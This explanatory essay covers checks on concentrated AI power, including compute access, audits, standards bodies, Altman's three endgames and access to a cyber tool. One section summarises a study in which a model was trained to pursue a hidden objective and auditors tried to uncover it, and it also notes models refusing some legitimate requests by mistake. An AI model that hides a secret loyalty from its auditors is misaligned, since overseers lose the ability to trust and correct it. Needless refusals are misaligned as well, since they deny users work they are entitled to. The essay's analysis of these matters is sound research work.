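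People also need machines to run open models. In an interview reported in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO says it's 'quite terrible' for your PC to have RAM*, Altman said it was wasteful to put scarce memory chips in home computers that use them 5% of the time. If memory is really in short supply, his argument is reasonable, because one fully used machine in a data centre could do the work of twenty such computers. But a user whose provider cuts her off can carry on only if she has her own machine. As Tom's Hardware points out, the argument also suits OpenAI's business, which mainly sells access to models in data centres.

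Governments can reduce this dependence by providing public computing capacity for universities, small companies and independent auditors. This is expensive, and the existing facilities are small. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened fully in 2025, uses about 5 megawatts, roughly half a percent of Colossus 2's capacity. A public computer of this size can test many models but is too small to train one that rivals the best. Public facilities can also depend on the companies they are meant to counterbalance. When the United States began a pilot of its national AI research resource in 2024, Nvidia and Microsoft contributed tens of millions of dollars' worth of technology and computing credits.

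Buying from several suppliers is meant to keep a single company, or a leader allied with it, from controlling every system an army depends on. Forethought adds that no one person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. In 2021 the Pentagon cancelled a cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion that it had awarded to Microsoft alone, and it later split the replacement among four companies.

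Buying from several suppliers takes extra work to make the systems fit together and keep them all secure. Two suppliers may also build on the same underlying model, so buying from both would add little independence. Having several suppliers also gives the buyer more freedom than it gives the public, as when the Pentagon turned from Anthropic to OpenAI. It protects citizens from their own government only if the law imposes the same limits on every supplier.

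### AI that refuses an unlawful order

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. This long document describes how the company wants the model to behave, and the company also uses it in training. In one passage, known as the "many hands" argument, Anthropic notes that people who seize power need many others to cooperate. Because AI could do that work instead, the company wants Claude to refuse to help with a seizure of power, as a conscientious soldier would, even if the request comes from Anthropic. It tells Claude to consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, remains accountable to courts or elections, and is acting openly.

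This addresses the step in which the powerful come to need other people less. A recently disputed account of OpenAI's past illustrates the human check that would be lost. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders against*, which summarises a New Yorker investigation, reports that executives once discussed getting world powers to bid against one another for the company's technology, and dropped the idea only after employees talked about quitting. OpenAI denies that anyone took such a plan seriously. If the account is accurate, employees who could not be replaced quickly stopped a plan that no regulator or court knew about.

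AI that refuses is a weaker check in several ways. All copies of a model tend to make the same decision, and a plotter can divide a plan into tasks that look harmless separately. Whoever controls the weights can also train the refusals away. Anthropic's constitution doesn't cover some models the company builds for specialised uses. Models also refuse some requests by mistake, and the Pentagon's complaint about Claude was partly that an army can't plan around such refusals.

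A developer could also capture this safeguard by defining legitimate power to suit itself. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes treating some advanced AI systems as a fourth kind of social actor beside people, the state and enterprises, with checks and balances among the four modelled on federalism and the separation of powers. It presents this as a claim about what the systems do, not about whether they are persons. But if Claude refuses an order because Anthropic trained it to, Claude and Anthropic are not yet two independent centres of power. Counting them separately would make control look more divided than it is, and might help a company blame its model for the company's decisions.

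### Finding hidden loyalties

A model might appear to refuse such orders while secretly serving one person. Forethought therefore wants auditors to examine the model, its training data and the code used to train it.

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and other Anthropic researchers, tested whether auditors can find a model's hidden aim. The researchers trained a model to pursue such an aim, then asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams that could examine the weights and training data found the aim. The fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, did not. This is good evidence that auditors' access matters. It is much weaker evidence that an audit would catch a real plot, because the teams knew they were looking for a problem and no powerful executive was trying to mislead them.

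Deep access also creates a security risk, since every outsider who handles the weights could leak them. An executive could defeat the audit by submitting one version of the model and deploying another. If auditors use AI to read millions of lines of training data, they have to be sure that this AI doesn't share the loyalty they're looking for.

Employees may know what an audit misses. *OpenAI 8: The Right to Warn*, a blog post sympathetic to OpenAI's critics, reports that Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote a memo about the company's poor security and sent it to the board after a serious incident. OpenAI later fired him, officially for leaking information, and he says the company told him it would not have done so without the memo. This is one side's account, but an employee who hears it might well stay quiet.

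California's 2025 law on frontier AI bars developers from punishing staff who report certain serious dangers. It mainly covers employees whose job is to assess or manage such risks, so an engineer who comes across a hidden loyalty in someone else's code may have less protection. Protecting whistleblowers makes companies' work somewhat less confidential and leads to false alarms. A company can weaken the protection by restricting who sees sensitive work, or by replacing those people with AI so that nobody is left to report anything. Whistleblower protection is therefore most useful before AI does most of the research.

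### Auditors, resident evaluators and expiry dates

Illinois's SB 315 relies on independent audits of companies that develop frontier models. These audits are meant to keep the checks on developers from weakening, because officials would no longer have to rely on a company's own account of its safety measures. The auditor's independence depends a lot on who chooses and pays them.

The best evidence on this comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to hire their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment that changed this for some factories, chosen at random. Their auditors were randomly assigned and paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and other inspectors rechecked some of the readings. The auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory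 met the standard, and the factories polluted less. A smokestack is far easier to measure than an AI model, and the experiment changed several rules at once. But the auditors' incentives clearly mattered, so a law that lets a developer pick and pay its auditor gives the developer the most obvious means of capturing the auditor.

OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it was working on a standards body with Google and Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. Its planned tasks include setting rules for reporting incidents and accrediting auditors, according to 李's Chinese news report *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, so the founders would help decide who is qualified to audit them. The report also describes fears that SAFA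 could become a barrier to developers of open models. The heads of Meta and Nvidia object that it would protect the leading companies from competition, although both have an interest in lighter rules.

The three companies are modelling SAFA on FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers. But FINRA answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) says that SAFA will probably operate independently of government control. That would protect it from a president who wanted to punish one of its members, but leave nobody above it to correct a rule that favoured its members.

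Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators is more intrusive. ETV Bharat quotes his promise to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic so that they could notice problems between audits. This makes exclusive access harder to hide, but it also creates a security risk, and Anthropic could withdraw the evaluators' access because it is voluntary.

Banks have had resident examiners for much longer. Carmen Segarra worked inside Goldman Sachs for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which fired her in 2012. She said her superiors had pressed her to soften a finding about the bank. They denied it, and a court dismissed her lawsuit without deciding who was right. An internal review in 2009 had found that the New York Fed's supervisors deferred too much to banks. Evaluators who spend years in one laboratory could likewise come to see its problems as its managers do. Rotating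 them between companies would help, but some expertise would be lost.

Expiry dates address the last step in the argument, where the result becomes hard to reverse. A legislature might allow an agency to let AI decide benefit claims for two years, after which the permission would lapse unless lawmakers renewed it. Who can renew it is crucial. American law ends a national emergency after a year unless the president extends it. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in 1979, and presidents have extended it for more than forty years. But a surveillance power in the Patriot Act lapsed in March 2020 because both houses of Congress had to agree to keep it and they didn't.

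Expiry dates can interrupt useful programmes, and they give lobbyists a regular chance to ask for changes. They also work only if the agency could manage without the AI. If it has dismissed everyone who knew how to judge a claim, lawmakers may renew the permission because they have no alternative. To avoid this, the agency would have to keep some trained staff and keep them in practice, which costs money every year.

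### The case for central control

Several of these measures put dangerous tools in more hands. The strongest argument for central control is that this could be disastrous even if almost everybody behaves well, because the responsible holders can't undo what one irresponsible holder does. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each holder of a model independently has a 1% chance of using it to release an engineered disease. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 5% with five holders (1 − 0.99⁵) and about 63% with a hundred.

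Central control could also reduce racing. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, modelled teams that compete to build powerful AI and can go faster by neglecting safety. In the model, extra teams can increase the danger because each has more reason to cut corners. The danger also rises when teams know more about one another's progress. This is a problem for pluralists who want developers to publish what their systems can do, although the same information helps outsiders notice a developer that is neglecting safety.

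A single controller with no rivals would be free to wait. But a national monopoly would still compete with other countries, and merging a country's companies might make the international race more intense. A holder without rivals can also do things that one among many can't, such as using the model to stay in power. The calculation about engineered disease leaves this out, because it treats the central holder as no more dangerous than any other. The case for central control is therefore strongest where a single misuse would kill great numbers of people and defences are slow, and much weaker where many defenders could make good use of the same tool.

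### Altman's three endgames

According to *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future* (Revell, 2026), Altman said in September 2026 that the two biggest risks from AI were losing control of it and concentrating too much power. In mid-October he reportedly described three possible outcomes to OpenAI's employees. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 calls this a memo, but The Information's original report, *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI, Including One Where a Single Firm*, says only that he told employees, so there may have been no document.

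His first outcome is a world authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency. According to Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar con* (2026), it would audit the most powerful systems before release and control how much computing power the world used. Altman reportedly preferred this outcome. Competing laboratories would still build the models, but the authority would decide whether they could release them. A laboratory that thought a decision unfair could appeal to its own government, and engineers could still change employers.

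The authority would need China's cooperation, as Inc. Russia points out, and governments would have to settle who gives up an advantage first, a question that helped to defeat the Baruch Plan. Its task would also be harder than controlling uranium in one respect, because model weights can be copied. Large data centres are easier to find than copied weights, so the authority would probably have to start with them. The companies that first reached a limit on computing power could then use it to protect their lead, since newcomers would never be allowed to overtake them.

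Altman called the second outcome the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The main laboratories would merge, or work under one organisation modelled on CERN, the European centre for particle physics, and supply models to participating countries. Of the three plans, this one does the most to end racing, at least among its members. It also removes the rivals who could expose a bad decision or hire a researcher who had protested against one. Member governments could divide control by requiring several of them to approve each release, but other countries would have no vote and no comparable laboratory. Infobae describes SAFA as a smaller version of this plan. It looks more like a private version of the first plan, because it would leave the companies separate and set rules for them.

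In the third, one company builds AI that can improve itself and grows rich enough to cut its rivals off from chips, or as Altman put it, to "melt everyone else's GPUs". Nobody outside the company could effectively object. Altman called this outcome terrible and said he included it for completeness. He named it after Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. The name is somewhat misleading, because Yudkowsky had used burning the world's AI chips as an example of what somebody might have to do to prevent a catastrophe, not as a business strategy. In 2023 he called for a halt to the most advanced AI development.

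OpenAI plans to decide within a year which outcome to support. Inc. Russia reports that Altman told staff the company must not let competitors gain on it. A company can sincerely prefer a world authority and still race until one exists. But if every laboratory waits for the others, whichever gets furthest ahead may make the choice.

### Who should receive a dangerous cyber tool

Suppose a developer has a model that can find serious, unknown flaws in the software that hospitals, banks and power stations use, and write programs to exploit them. By 2026 this had become plausible. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of such flaws. In *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), Altman said he expected people to find many more serious vulnerabilities in existing code. The developer could release the model to everyone, to one government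 agency, or to several independent bodies, such as a security agency, a group of software makers, a university and a hospital association.

| Who receives it | Who gains | Who can object | What remains unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Defenders and criminals at the same time | Anyone can publish a flaw, but nobody can stop the release afterwards if the weights are open | Systems whose owners are slow to install fixes |
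| One agency | The agency, which can have flaws fixed or use them for spying | Courts and legislators, if they learn what the agency is doing | Everyone who uses software with flaws the agency keeps secret |
| Several independent bodies | The members and the people they serve | Any member, by reporting a flaw that others want to hide | Organisations that no member represents, and slow ones |

The danger of giving it to one agency has a precedent. According to press reports, America's National Security Agency exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows for about five years and told the company only after losing control of its hacking tool. Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017, and a month later a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool.

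Adding bodies makes misuse more likely but secrecy less likely, so the developer has to balance the two risks. In a made-up example, each body has a 1% chance of misusing or leaking the model. Each also finds the same flaw and has a 50% chance of keeping it secret for its own purposes. The flaw stays unfixed only if they all keep it secret.

| Number of bodies | Chance of misuse or a leak | Chance that the flaw stays secret |
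|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50% |
| 3 | 3% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.1% |

Going from one body to five makes secrecy much less likely and adds about four percentage points to the risk of a leak. Going from five to ten adds nearly five more points but makes secrecy only three points less likely. A leak may do far more harm than one hidden flaw, so the developer can't simply add the two columns. The numbers also hold only if the bodies decide independently. If all five depend on the same government for money, they may keep the same secrets, and the developer has accepted the extra risk of a leak for little benefit.

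A deadline can make the arrangement less dependent on the members' goodwill. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. The group of bodies could adopt the same rule, so that no member could keep a flaw secret indefinitely. The developer could then release the model more widely once the makers had fixed the worst flaws. Publication would still expose anyone who hadn't installed the fixes. In May 2017 criminals used the tool stolen from the NSA to spread WannaCry, a program that disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 health service trusts, even though Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier.
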